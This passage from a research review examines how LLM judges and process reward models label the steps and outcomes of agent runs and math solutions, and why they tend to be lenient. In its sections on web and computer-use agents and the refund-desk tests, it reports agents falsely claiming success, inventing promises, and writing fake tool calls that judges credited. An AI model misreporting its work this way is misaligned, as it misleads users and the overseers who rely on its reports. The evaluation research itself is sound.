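*AgentRx* (2026) similarly argues for labelling the root cause of a failure rather than the first thing that went wrong. In its example, an existing dataset attributes the failure to a web-browsing agent that couldn't reliably open some documents. *AgentRx* attributes it to another agent saving a file to the wrong path, because later steps relied on the missing data and the run could no longer recover.

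Such labels depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe directly. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, acknowledges this and calls an error unrecoverable only in the sense that the researchers never saw the agent recover from it.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) treats the first unsuccessful search query as legitimate exploration, but blames the agent for each repetition. AgentProcessBench treats repeated failures similarly, but typically gives the first attempt a separate neutral label.

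Mathematics graders also disagree about how to mark steps that follow an error. Some examiners use "error carried forward" marking, which gives credit for later work that would be right if the mistaken value were correct. Pandit and colleagues rejected this for Hard2Verify because a competition proof has to be correct throughout to get full marks. Step 2 of the monitor run would get credit under error carried forward but none under Hard2Verify's rule, just as its label as an agent step depends on the labeling rule.

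### The case for error propagation

Fan and colleagues adopted error propagation to make labelling less ambiguous and to avoid rewarding steps that build on a mistake. Without it, the agent in the example would get +1 for ordering monitors the user couldn't afford, and a developer who used these labels as rewards would encourage the agent to act on a false price. Under the rule, the penalty ends when the agent corrects the mistake or moves to a subtask that doesn't depend on it.

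The drawback is that the judge has to track which steps depend on which. It may reject a series of good steps because it wrongly flagged an earlier one, or approve everything that follows an early error it missed.

Fan and colleagues tested the rule by having judges choose among eight attempts at each GAIA task. Each judge first kept the attempts it thought had succeeded, then used its step labels to choose among those. The researchers compared judges that applied error propagation with judges that assessed every step independently. All the results are multiples of 1/53, which implies there were 53 tasks.

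| Judge | Tasks solved with error propagation | Tasks solved without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% (26) | 52.8% (28) | +2 tasks |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 64.2% (34) | 50.9% (27) | −7 tasks |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 58.5% (31) | 52.8% (28) | −3 tasks |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the rule can help when the judge is good at recognising how errors spread. That is plausible, and it would explain why the three judges are within one task of each other without the rule. But the evidence is thin, because the changes of two and three tasks could easily be chance.

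Even a net loss of seven tasks is convincing only if very few tasks changed in the opposite direction. If seven got worse and none got better, a sign test gives about a 1.6% probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance. If nine got worse and two got better, the probability is 6.5%. Fan and colleagues report only the totals, not how many tasks changed in each direction. Their experiment also measures how well a judge selects attempts, so it can't show that error propagation describes each step most accurately.

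### Testing the claim

AgentProcessBench can't establish that tool use is harder to verify, because Fan and colleagues didn't run its judges on mathematics. Comparing the judges' scores with those from mathematical benchmarks isn't safe either, because AgentProcessBench has three labels, while most mathematical sets have two, and the share of correct steps also differs. If we ignore neutral steps, a judge that passes 95% of correct steps and catches half of the wrong ones would have an accuracy of 78% on a set where 63% of steps are correct, as in AgentProcessBench, and 88% on a set where 84% are, as in PRMBench. The ten-point gap would come entirely from the share of correct steps, not from difficulty.

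The form of the question also affects judges' scores. Pandit and colleagues asked judges to find the first error in the same proofs in two ways, by naming it directly or by labelling every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 rose from 52.5 to 62.8 when it labelled every step, while that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. A comparison between tool use and mathematics could easily show differences of this size if the two benchmarks worded their prompts differently.

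Mathematical derivations also vary widely in how hard they are to check. On Hard2Verify, weak judges approve nearly every step, much as they do with agent runs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 for finding first errors on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. About 10% of the ProcessBench problems are open-ended, compared with 78.5% of the Hard2Verify samples. The Hard2Verify problems are also more difficult, so open-endedness may not explain the whole drop. Still, the results on Hard2Verify's olympiad proofs suggest that open-endedness matters even without tools, whereas AgentProcessBench's contrast between open-ended tool use and rigid derivation does not separate the effect of open-endedness from that of tool use.

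Olympiad proofs may well be harder for people to verify than tool use. Most of the Hard2Verify annotators had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, while AgentProcessBench accepted annotators with an undergraduate degree in computer science.

Some tool use is easy to check because a program can do it. Rezaeian and colleagues use a program, without a language model, to replay each run and test every call. The program checks that the tool exists, the arguments have the right form, any values the call refers to are available, and the environment accepts the action. Any sequence of valid calls passes, so the program doesn't need a reference path. For many tasks, a program can also inspect the final state, for example to see whether the right contact has been deleted.

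Every call in the monitor run would pass these checks, including the order that broke the user's spending limit. Rezaeian and colleagues stress that a call can be executable without being correct or what the user intended. They also note that an agent working on a website or through a computer's screen may see only part of the state, which makes it harder to define which actions are valid.

If a mathematical proof is written in Lean, software can verify every step with a certainty that most agent tasks lack. The software can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant to prove. But this question of intent is limited to the statement and its definitions, whereas in a customer-service conversation it can come up again with every message.

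*SCI-PRM* comes closest to a direct comparison. It evaluated the same judges on steps with and without tool calls across four scientific benchmarks, and GPT-5-Mini did much worse on steps with tool calls. This is evidence that tool use is harder to verify, though the two groups of steps may differ in other ways. A PRM trained for this kind of material did well on both groups, so at least some of the difficulty seems to come from a lack of suitable training rather than from anything inherent in tool use.

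Xi and colleagues also applied one method to both agent tasks and mathematics, but they measured how well it guided a search. On mathematical problems, with Qwen2.5-3B and their largest search, it scored 73.4, against 72.9 for an outcome reward model. Such results show whether step scores help a model find answers, but not how many steps the judge labels correctly.

### A narrower claim

The evidence does not support the claim that tool use is generally harder to verify than mathematics. An invalid call to a contact list, for example, is far easier to catch than a subtle gap in an olympiad proof. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that in tool use more of what makes a step right or wrong can lie outside the text the judge reads. Whether a step is correct may depend on the state of a database or on what the user meant, so even a judge that reasons perfectly can lack the information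 it needs. Researchers also have to make more choices about what a label means, because agents explore, recover from errors and take actions with lasting effects.

A fair test would give the same judges the same problems in two forms. If the problem were to work out which customers are owed a refund, the text version would include all the orders and rules in the prompt, while the tool version would require the model to look them up. Both versions would need the same labels, the same rule for steps after a mistake and the same judging prompt. Researchers would also have to match the runs for length, share of wrong steps and kinds of error, and report TPR and TNR separately.

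Researchers could then add the complications one at a time, such as an ambiguous request, a policy with exceptions, or a database that changes during the run. In another condition, the judge could query the database. If tool use is fundamentally harder to verify, judges should be worse at telling right steps from wrong ones in the tool version, even when the record contains every relevant fact. If missing information is the main problem, the gap should appear when facts are hidden and shrink when the judge can look them up.

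## Judges of whole answers and whole agent runs: human labels and planted faults

Judges that give one verdict on a whole answer or agent run also tend to approve too much, but less consistently than judges of single steps. They are very lenient towards feedback on students' programs and often accept a computer-use agent's false claim of success. On runs by web agents, some judges are mildly lenient and others reject many successful runs. In tests with planted faults, a judge can flag most of the faulty runs without detecting any of the faults.

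### Feedback on students' programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models comment on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged every comment as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the nearly 6,000 comments written by six of the models.

Most judges had a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would still be about 91% accurate. Thakur and colleagues reported in 2024 that language-model judges tend to be lenient, and Jain and colleagues later measured that tendency.

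Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, but also the lowest TPR, 83.8%. Its *d′* was about 1.1, so it separated valid comments from invalid ones no better than a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. It just called comments invalid more readily, with a *c* of about 0.4, compared with 1.2 for that judge.

Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's objections may come from the definition of a valid comment. The experts accepted style suggestions and redundant remarks, such as explanations of what the code does. The judges were prompted to decide whether each comment accurately addresses the student's mistake, and a judge that took this literally would reject both kinds. They make up about 16% of the valid comments, which is also the share that Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected. The match may be a coincidence, since Jain and colleagues don't report which comments it rejected.

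The judges often missed the same invalid comments. All 14 judges approved the same 26% of the invalid comments (29% according to a figure caption), and all 14 objected to only 2%. If each judge had independently missed 80% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have missed the same comment only about 4% of the time. Some invalid comments must therefore be hard for all of these models to recognise.

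Most judges overestimated how good the commenting models were, but the largest single error was an underestimate. One judge put the share of valid comments by Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%, compared with the experts' figure of 92.8%.

The prompt may have encouraged approval, because it presents the comments as a teaching assistant's and its worked example shows a comment with the verdict "valid". But it also warns that the comments may be invalid, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain a TNR as low as 25%. Jain and colleagues tested only this kind of feedback and leave open whether the same rates hold elsewhere.

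### Runs by web agents

Failures are much more common in agent runs than in these comments, so the usual measures behave differently. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks, with tasks such as shopping, posting on a forum and updating records in business software. Six experts recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it risked unwanted side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating actions. On a subset of runs labelled by two people, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

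None of the 12 judges reached a precision of 70%, so more than 30% of the runs that each judge approved were failures. Precision depends heavily on the share of all runs that succeeded, so a low value does not by itself show that a judge is lenient. The published percentages are exact enough to recover the counts on the three largest benchmarks for the judge with the highest precision, GPT-4o with a text description of the final page.

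| Benchmark | Runs | Successful runs | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 89% | 76% |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 | 86% | 80% |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 | 56% | 94% |

Across the three benchmarks, this judge approved 81% of the successes and rejected 85% of the failures. Its precision is low mainly because failures outnumber successes by almost three to one. With equal numbers of each, its precision would be about 85%. It was mildly lenient on WebArena and VisualWebArena, but on WorkArena++, which has long office tasks, it rejected nearly half of the successful runs.

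The benchmarks' own automatic rules were even stricter and counted only 55.9% of the successful runs as successes across all five benchmarks. The rules for one WebArena task require the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gives the name in a full sentence fails.

When the GPT-4o judges approved a failed run, they had often accepted the agent's account of it. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one in the first row but wrote that it was in the second, and the judge accepted this. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In a third run, the agent found the travel time it had to report but then wrote that the task was impossible, and the judge overlooked the missing answer.

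The same judge can be lenient about one kind of fault and harsh about another. When Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the text description of the page, it detected only 46% of the runs in which the agent got stuck in a loop, and only 17% when they added a screenshot. But it reported side effects far too often, and only about 7% of those reports were correct.

The human labels may be too generous. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 of the most convincing successes in AgentRewardBench and rejected eight. In one of the rejected runs, the task was to find a product whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one whose picture showed a mobile screenshot. If the benchmark contains many such mistakes, its judges are more lenient than the table suggests.

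#### Later tests on the same runs

In more recent results on AgentRewardBench, judges tended to be too harsh. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used 292 of the runs, 32% of which were successful. The judges that write out a verdict had a precision of 77% to 89% but recognised only 35% to 65% of the successes. These figures imply that each rejected at least 90% of the failures. Every judge saw at most 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step, which may have removed some of the claims that misled the earlier judges.

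Kev-4B, a small model that outputs a probability of success, was more lenient at a cut-off of 0.5. It approved 88% of the successful runs, but only 65.3% of the runs it approved had succeeded.

Judges also miss a larger share of successes as runs get longer. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of the original AgentRewardBench verdicts, in which the GPT-4o judge recognised 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs and 36% among the longest third. The other two judges in the analysis show the same pattern. A judge that marks long runs as failures will usually be right, because the human annotators judged that 94% of the runs that exceeded their step limit had failed, but it will underrate any agent that succeeds slowly.

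A judge's error rates on one agent may therefore not hold for another. When the analysts corrected each agent's success rate using the judge's error rates on the other agents, the results ranged from 18.6 points too low to 9.7 points too high.

Wan and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.935 for their trained judge, SeekJudge-9B, on AgentRewardBench. At the same false-positive rate as CUAJudge, it recognised 70% of the successes, compared with CUAJudge's 54%. Because the false-positive rates match, the improvement does not come only from a different threshold.

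### Credit for work the agent did not do

Judges of computer-use agents look more consistently lenient. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs on the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu, 43% of which were successful. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. In the failed runs they accepted, the agent had typically declared the task complete. The paper found that the judges relied more on the agent's narrative than on the screen.

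Human labelers counted a run as a failure if the agent gave the right answer without obtaining or checking it in the environment. The judges' prompt contained the same rule, so a difference in instructions can't explain why the judges accepted such runs.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were among the few judges that Sun and colleagues considered accurate enough to trust. But on a harder set of 284 runs, even the best judge was right less than 70% of the time, and the average was 52%. The human annotators had also disagreed on most of these runs, so some of the judges' errors probably concern borderline cases.

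Other cases are clear-cut. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 42 models as agents on 233 tasks. A judge, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, scored 4,096 of the runs in whole or in part. Simple rules picked out 182 positive scores with little evidence of work behind them, for example because the agent had called no tool or written no file. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed these and found 143 unsupported.

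| Pattern | What happened before the judge gave credit | Unsupported scores |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock loop | The agent repeated itself until it ran out of context | 86 |
| Rubric leakage | The judge mistook the reference answer in its scoring guide for the agent's answer | 26 |
| Pseudo-tool-call credulity | The agent wrote text that resembled a tool call but never ran the tool | 20 |
| Output instability | The agent's output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
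| Timeout with credit | The agent ran out of time | 4 |

In one case of rubric leakage, an agent had to find unusual values in a table and answered that there were none. The judge credited it with finding the two unusual values listed in the rubric. In another run, an agent had to write its answer to a file. It put the right answer inside text that looked like a write command, but it never created the file, and the judge gave it full marks.

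Deadlock loops are an extreme form of the wasteful repetition that AgentProcessBench labels −1. All 86 loops and 124 of the 143 unsupported scores came from models that Liu and colleagues ran on their own hardware with a limited context. How often a judge makes such mistakes therefore depends a lot on the agents it judges.

The 143 cases are only 3.5% of the judge's scores, but this is not an estimate of its false-positive rate, because an agent that used many tools and still got the wrong result would easily pass the initial rules. The audit also examined only positive scores, so it couldn't find any that were too low. As a check, human experts scored a sample of 100 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.098 before the audit's corrections and 0.049 after.

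#### When the judge objects and nothing happens

A low catch rate can also come from the system around the judge. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a company's agent for ordering food and drink. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automatic quality gate flagged none of the conversations.

In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping basket or the step where the customer confirms the order. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores anyway. It depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks.

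The gate's catch rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of how lenient the judge was. The notes also don't show that the judge was accurate, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the notes were right.

### Faults planted in correct runs

Researchers can also plant faults in correct agent runs, much as PRMBench does in mathematical solutions. Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) does this with a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. A fixed script checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, reads the refund policy and checks whether the customer is eligible. It then pays the refund or passes the case to a human, and replies to the customer.

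A program makes each faulty run from a correct one, called its clean parent. It changes one thing in the script's actions and replays them, so that all later tool results are consistent with the change. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault.

Mohammadi used Qwen2.5-14B as a judge in two ways. The reply-only judge receives the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The step-checking judge receives the whole run and instructions to check every step.

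| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Flagged by the reply-only judge | Flagged by the step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 100% |
| Pays without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Pays more than the authorised amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% | 96% |
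| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean runs) | – | 33% | 0% |

The first four faults don't alter the reply, so the reply-only judge receives the same text as for the clean parent. It can't detect these faults, yet it flags between 34% and 76% of the runs that contain them. If a test reported only the share of faulty runs flagged (which Mohammadi calls recall, and which is the TNR), the judge would appear to catch most of the unauthorised payments.

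Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags. It is zero for the four invisible faults and only +0.16 for invented promises. For early stops it is +0.66, because the judge flags every faulty run but also about a third of the clean parents.

The flag rates for the invisible faults differ because the judge flags some kinds of clean reply more often than others. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent passed the case to a human because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. An agent can pay the wrong amount only when a refund is due, so the program planted this fault in runs that the judge would often have flagged anyway.

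For the same reason, even TPR and TNR together can overstate how well a judge detects faults. Over all six faults, the reply-only judge has a TNR of 61% and a TPR of 67%, so TPR + TNR − 1 is 0.28, but its paired discrimination is 0.16. The unpaired figure is higher because it compares faulty runs with a different mix of clean runs, and that difference raises the judge's score.

Catch rates can be unstable. When the reply-only judge was rerun in October 2026 on the same runs with the same instructions, but with newer software for running the model, it flagged 20% to 26% of the runs with invisible faults, down from 34% to 76%. Its paired discrimination was again zero.

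### Checking steps without checking the reply

The step-checking judge, by contrast, flagged all 200 cases of the four invisible faults and none of the 100 clean runs, for a paired discrimination of +1.00. With only 100 clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty and the judge caught all of them, about 41% of its flags would be false alarms.

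However, the judge rarely caught invented promises. In one run, the reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although the record mentioned no subscription. The judge found all six steps correct and approved the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. The program used four invented sentences. The judge caught the one about a voucher all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

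Inattention to the reply can't fully explain the misses. The judge discussed the reply in its reasoning in 39 of the 41 runs it missed, and in 11 of them it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. Judges of web agents similarly accepted false accounts of what the agent had done. A majority vote of three separate verdicts didn't help, mostly because all three missed the same promises.

Mohammadi also tested the effect of the judge's instructions separately from the effect of what it sees. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its paired discrimination on the four invisible faults fell from +1.00 to +0.69. It still flagged every unchecked payment and every payment for the wrong amount, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. A judge can easily overlook a useless but harmless-looking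 step unless its instructions tell it to check each step.

### A judge that flags everything

Llama-3.1-8B, given the same step-checking instructions, erred in the opposite direction, flagging 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Its TNR of 99% is higher than the 14B judge's 86%, but its paired discrimination is about zero. Its ordinary F1, with "faulty" as the positive class, is 0.85, about what a judge would get by flagging every run in this set.

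The model's verdicts on whether a run contained a fault were useless, but it could often locate a fault that was there. In 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, it named the step where the program had planted the fault. One prompt isn't enough to tell whether the model could have applied a better threshold.

A catch rate therefore means little unless we also know how often the judge flags comparable clean runs.

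Another way to use planted faults is to show the judge the original and damaged versions and ask which is better. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) did this with text answers in four languages, using one 7B model as the judge. The model preferred the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. Such a comparison can measure discrimination but not leniency, because a judge that would approve both answers can still pick the better one. *BabelJudge* also defines nine faults for agent runs but reports no results for them.

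### From planted faults to an agent's own mistakes

The results from *trajectory-judge* cover two small models and one simulated support desk with a simple procedure. Any judge that sees only the request and the reply would also score zero on invisible faults, because nothing in its input distinguishes them. The other figures could change with a stronger model, and the result for invented promises is based on only four sentences.

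Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. When the program made the agent pay too much, it left the original reply unchanged, so the reply gave the correct amount while the record showed a different one. A judge that reads the whole run can notice this contradiction, but real agents may not produce it. In a separate trial, Mohammadi let Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 requests itself, and in all 20 runs where its reply mentioned a refund, the amount matched what the model had paid.

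A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of these 60 runs, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that read as if the case were resolved. The planted early stops all ended with the same message promising to get back to the customer, which is much easier to recognise as unfinished work.

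The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, more than the step-checking judge did. But it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker passed, while the step-checking judge flagged 4. In each of those four runs, the agent repeated a tool call. The checker has no rule against repetition, so these four flags could be correct detections of wasted steps or false alarms about harmless ones.

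## Where the bias comes from and what it does to selection and training

Researchers have proposed three causes of positive-label bias: most steps in the training data are correct, some wrong steps are labeled correct because the model later recovered, and weak judges can't do the task they are judging. The first two concern process reward models trained on step labels, so they don't directly explain why prompted models such as GPT-4o are also lenient. In theory, a lenient judge limits what a developer can gain by sampling more answers, and reinforcement learning amplifies some of the judge's mistakes, but experiments only partly support these predictions.

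### Mostly correct training data

In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the whole solutions. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias of PRMs to this imbalance and to the usual training objective. For a step with label *y* (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and score *r*, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

−[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)].

If a PRM cannot tell a group of steps apart, its loss is lowest when it gives them all the same score, equal to the share that are correct. If 73.1% are correct, every step scores 0.731 and passes a cut-off of 0.5. When the PRM has some evidence about a step, the score falls below 0.5 only if that evidence favours "wrong" by more than 2.7 to 1. Scoring steps this way maximises accuracy on such data, but it also lets most doubtful steps through.

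The signal-detection formulas give a rough estimate of this effect's size. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has a *d′* of about 1.2 on PRMBench. A judge with that sensitivity and a threshold suited to data in which 73.1% of steps are correct would have a TPR of about 92% and a TNR of about 40%. The PRM's actual rates are 95.4% and 30.7%. An imbalance of this size could therefore produce most of the leniency, although this PRM was trained on a different, larger dataset, in which the proportion of correct steps may not be the same.

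The experimental support is weaker. Agrawal and colleagues trained the same PRM further on matched pairs of one correct and one wrong step, so the two labels were equally common. With cross-entropy, its false-positive rate on PRMBench fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%, or to 67.0% with a much larger set of pairs. If imbalance were the main cause, balanced data should have helped more. But further training may not undo what the PRM had already learned. A better test would be to train two PRMs from scratch, one on balanced and one on unbalanced data.

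### Labels from sampled continuations

Because human step labels are expensive, many developers estimate them with a method called Monte Carlo estimation. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a model finish it several times, and check the final answers. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe two versions of this method in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. The soft version scores the step by the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard version labels the step correct if at least one continuation does.

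Both versions measure whether the model can still succeed, so a wrong step gets credit when the model later notices the mistake and fixes it. The hard version inflates credit more because it needs only one successful continuation. If the model recovers from a certain mistake only 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations recovers is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Conversely, a correct step loses credit when the model goes wrong afterwards.

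Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels on part of PRM800K and found that they agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. A stronger model didn't necessarily raise agreement, which was 63.1% with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 65.5% with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. These figures don't show which kind of labelling error was more common.

The researchers then tried to clean the labels. First, a language model checked whether each successful continuation had explicitly corrected the step in question. If it had, that continuation no longer counted as a success. Next, they trained a PRM on the cleaned labels and replaced any label that differed strongly from the PRM's score. They repeated this second stage three times, allowing a smaller difference each time.

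To measure the effect of cleaning, they trained the same base model on each version of the labels, which covered about a million steps. The table shows the results averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench.

| Training labels | First errors found | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels from eight continuations | 20% | 71% |
| The same, with self-corrections discounted | 35% | 72% |
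| The same, with doubtful labels also revised | 47% | 74% |

The PRM found more than twice as many errors without rejecting more correct solutions, so it became better at telling good work from bad, not just stricter. This is good evidence that noisy labels cause PRMs to miss errors. But the second stage is riskier than these results suggest, because a PRM that revises its own training labels could entrench its mistakes.

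In one example, a solution for the prime factors of 10,101 correctly divides by 3 and 7 to get 481, then wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The PRM trained on the original labels gave this wrong step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 with the first stage of cleaning and to 35.8 with both.

Noisy labels can make a PRM too harsh as well as too lenient. The PRM trained on the original labels accepted only 60% of the correct solutions in the OlympiadBench part, and in another example it gave a low score to a correct conversion from base 3. Both results would be expected if correct steps had lost credit because of later failures.

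Credit for mistakes that the agent later recovers from could be a larger problem for tool-using agents. When Llama-4 Maverick followed an unverified plan on BFCL, most of its runs with an invalid call still succeeded. Many of those calls would probably be labeled correct if the labels were estimated from continuations.

### Judges that cannot do the task themselves

On Hard2Verify, the models that are worst at solving hard problems approve nearly every step. A judge that can't work out the right answer has little to compare a step with, so it is likely to miss errors.

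Weakness alone doesn't explain leniency, though, because some weak judges reject almost everything, as Llama-3.1-8B did at the simulated refund desk. A capable judge can also be lenient under one prompt and harsh under another. It is still unclear why so many prompted judges approve a step when they are unsure.

### The ceiling on Best-of-N

Suppose a developer samples *N* answers to a problem, a judge passes or rejects each one, and the developer picks at random among those that passed. Let *p* be the share of sampled answers that are correct (the base rate), *α* the judge's false-positive rate, and *β* the share of correct answers it rejects (1 − TPR).

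A share *p*(1 − *β*) of all answers is right and passes, while a share (1 − *p*)*α* is wrong and passes. As *N* grows, it becomes almost certain that at least one answer passes, and the chance that the chosen answer is right tends to

*p*(1 − *β*) / [*p*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *p*)*α*].

For a judge that never rejects a right answer, *β* is 0 and the limit becomes

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*α*].

Agrawal and colleagues call this a hard ceiling because extra sampling cannot raise accuracy above it. With *p* = 0.3, the ceiling is 0.46 for a judge that passes half of the wrong answers and 0.68 for one that passes a fifth of them. If the judge never passes a wrong answer, *α* is 0 and accuracy tends to 1. Rejecting right answers then only increases the number of samples the developer needs.

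The next table gives accuracy for *p* = 0.3 and different numbers of samples, assuming the developer picks at random if the judge rejects all the samples.

| Judge | *N* = 1 | *N* = 4 | *N* = 8 | *N* = 32 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 50% of wrong answers and all right ones | 30% | 45% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Passes 20% of wrong answers and all right ones | 30% | 61% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
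| Passes no wrong answers and 50% of right ones | 30% | 57% | 78% | 99.5% | 100% |

With four samples, the judge that rejects half of the right answers does slightly worse than the one that passes a fifth of the wrong answers, but with eight samples it does clearly better. False positives therefore matter most when the developer can draw many samples.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize reducing false positives. But false negatives also do harm in the long run unless there are no false positives at all. If the judge passes a fifth of the wrong answers, also rejecting half of the right ones lowers the ceiling from 0.68 to 0.52. The ceiling depends on the ratio *α*/(1 − *β*), so making the judge stricter doesn't raise it if the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fall by the same proportion.

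The derivation also makes several assumptions that real selection may not meet:

- The judge gives a two-valued verdict on whole answers. Many PRMs instead give graded scores to steps, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest combined score. Accuracy then depends on which answers reach the very top, and it can exceed the ceiling or even fall as *N* grows if a wrong answer gets the best score.
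- The samples are independent. In practice, a model may make the same mistake again and again, and a judge that accepts it once will probably accept it every time.
- The false-positive rate is the same for every problem. Suppose *p* is 0.3 on two problems, and the judge passes no wrong answers on one and all of them on the other. Its average false-positive rate is 0.5, but its average ceiling is 0.65, not 0.46.

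Choosing the most common answer among those the judge passes also removes the ceiling. Suppose 30% of samples give the right answer, and the wrong ones are spread evenly over ten different values, at 7% each. A judge that passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones leaves 3.5% of all samples on each wrong value, against 30% on the right one. With enough samples, the most common answer will almost certainly be right.

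### How training amplifies overrated steps

In reinforcement learning, the judge's score changes how the model behaves. A common objective rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the optimum that Agrawal and colleagues use, the trained model takes step *y* with probability

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*τ*) / *Z*,

where π₀ is the original probability, *r* is the score, *τ* sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the score sits in an exponent, a small overestimate can have a large effect.

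For example, suppose a model takes the right step 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time.

| Score of the right step | Score of the wrong step | *τ* | Chance of the right step after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 17% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the wrong step is a false positive in all four rows, but training makes the model worse only when the wrong step scores higher than the right one. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, because *Z* cancels it. A lenient threshold is therefore harmless in this setting as long as the ranking is right, but it does harm if the developer converts the scores to pass or fail, because both steps then earn the same reward and the model can't learn from the difference between them.

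In a guided search, where the judge chooses which partial solutions to continue, one overrated early step can also commit the search to a flawed path. In Best-of-N selection and in training, an overrated step can raise the score of the whole answer.

### Training a PRM on pairs of steps

Agrawal and colleagues propose a training method called PRISM that compares steps with each other. Each training pair has a correct step and a wrong step that follow the same partial solution. With *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ as their scores and σ as the logistic function, the loss is

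−log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻),

which falls as the correct step's lead grows. PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and used them as wrong continuations. In a quadratic equation, for instance, stating the final root before the simplifications that lead to it counts as wrong. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

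They then trained on easy pairs first and harder ones later, judging difficulty by the PRM's scores. They left out pairs in which the PRM scored the wrong step higher, because it would struggle to learn from them. About 132,000 pairs remained. The omitted pairs include the errors that would do the most harm in reinforcement learning.

On PRMBench, PRISM reduced the false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps the model rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. In signal-detection terms, *d′* barely changed, from about 1.18 to 1.21, while the criterion *c* fell from about 1.09 to 0.53. By this estimate, the PRM mostly became stricter, and a different cut-off on the original scores might have achieved nearly the same result. But Agrawal and colleagues compared the two PRMs over a range of cut-offs and found a better trade-off with PRISM, so it may have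 improved discrimination more than this estimate suggests.

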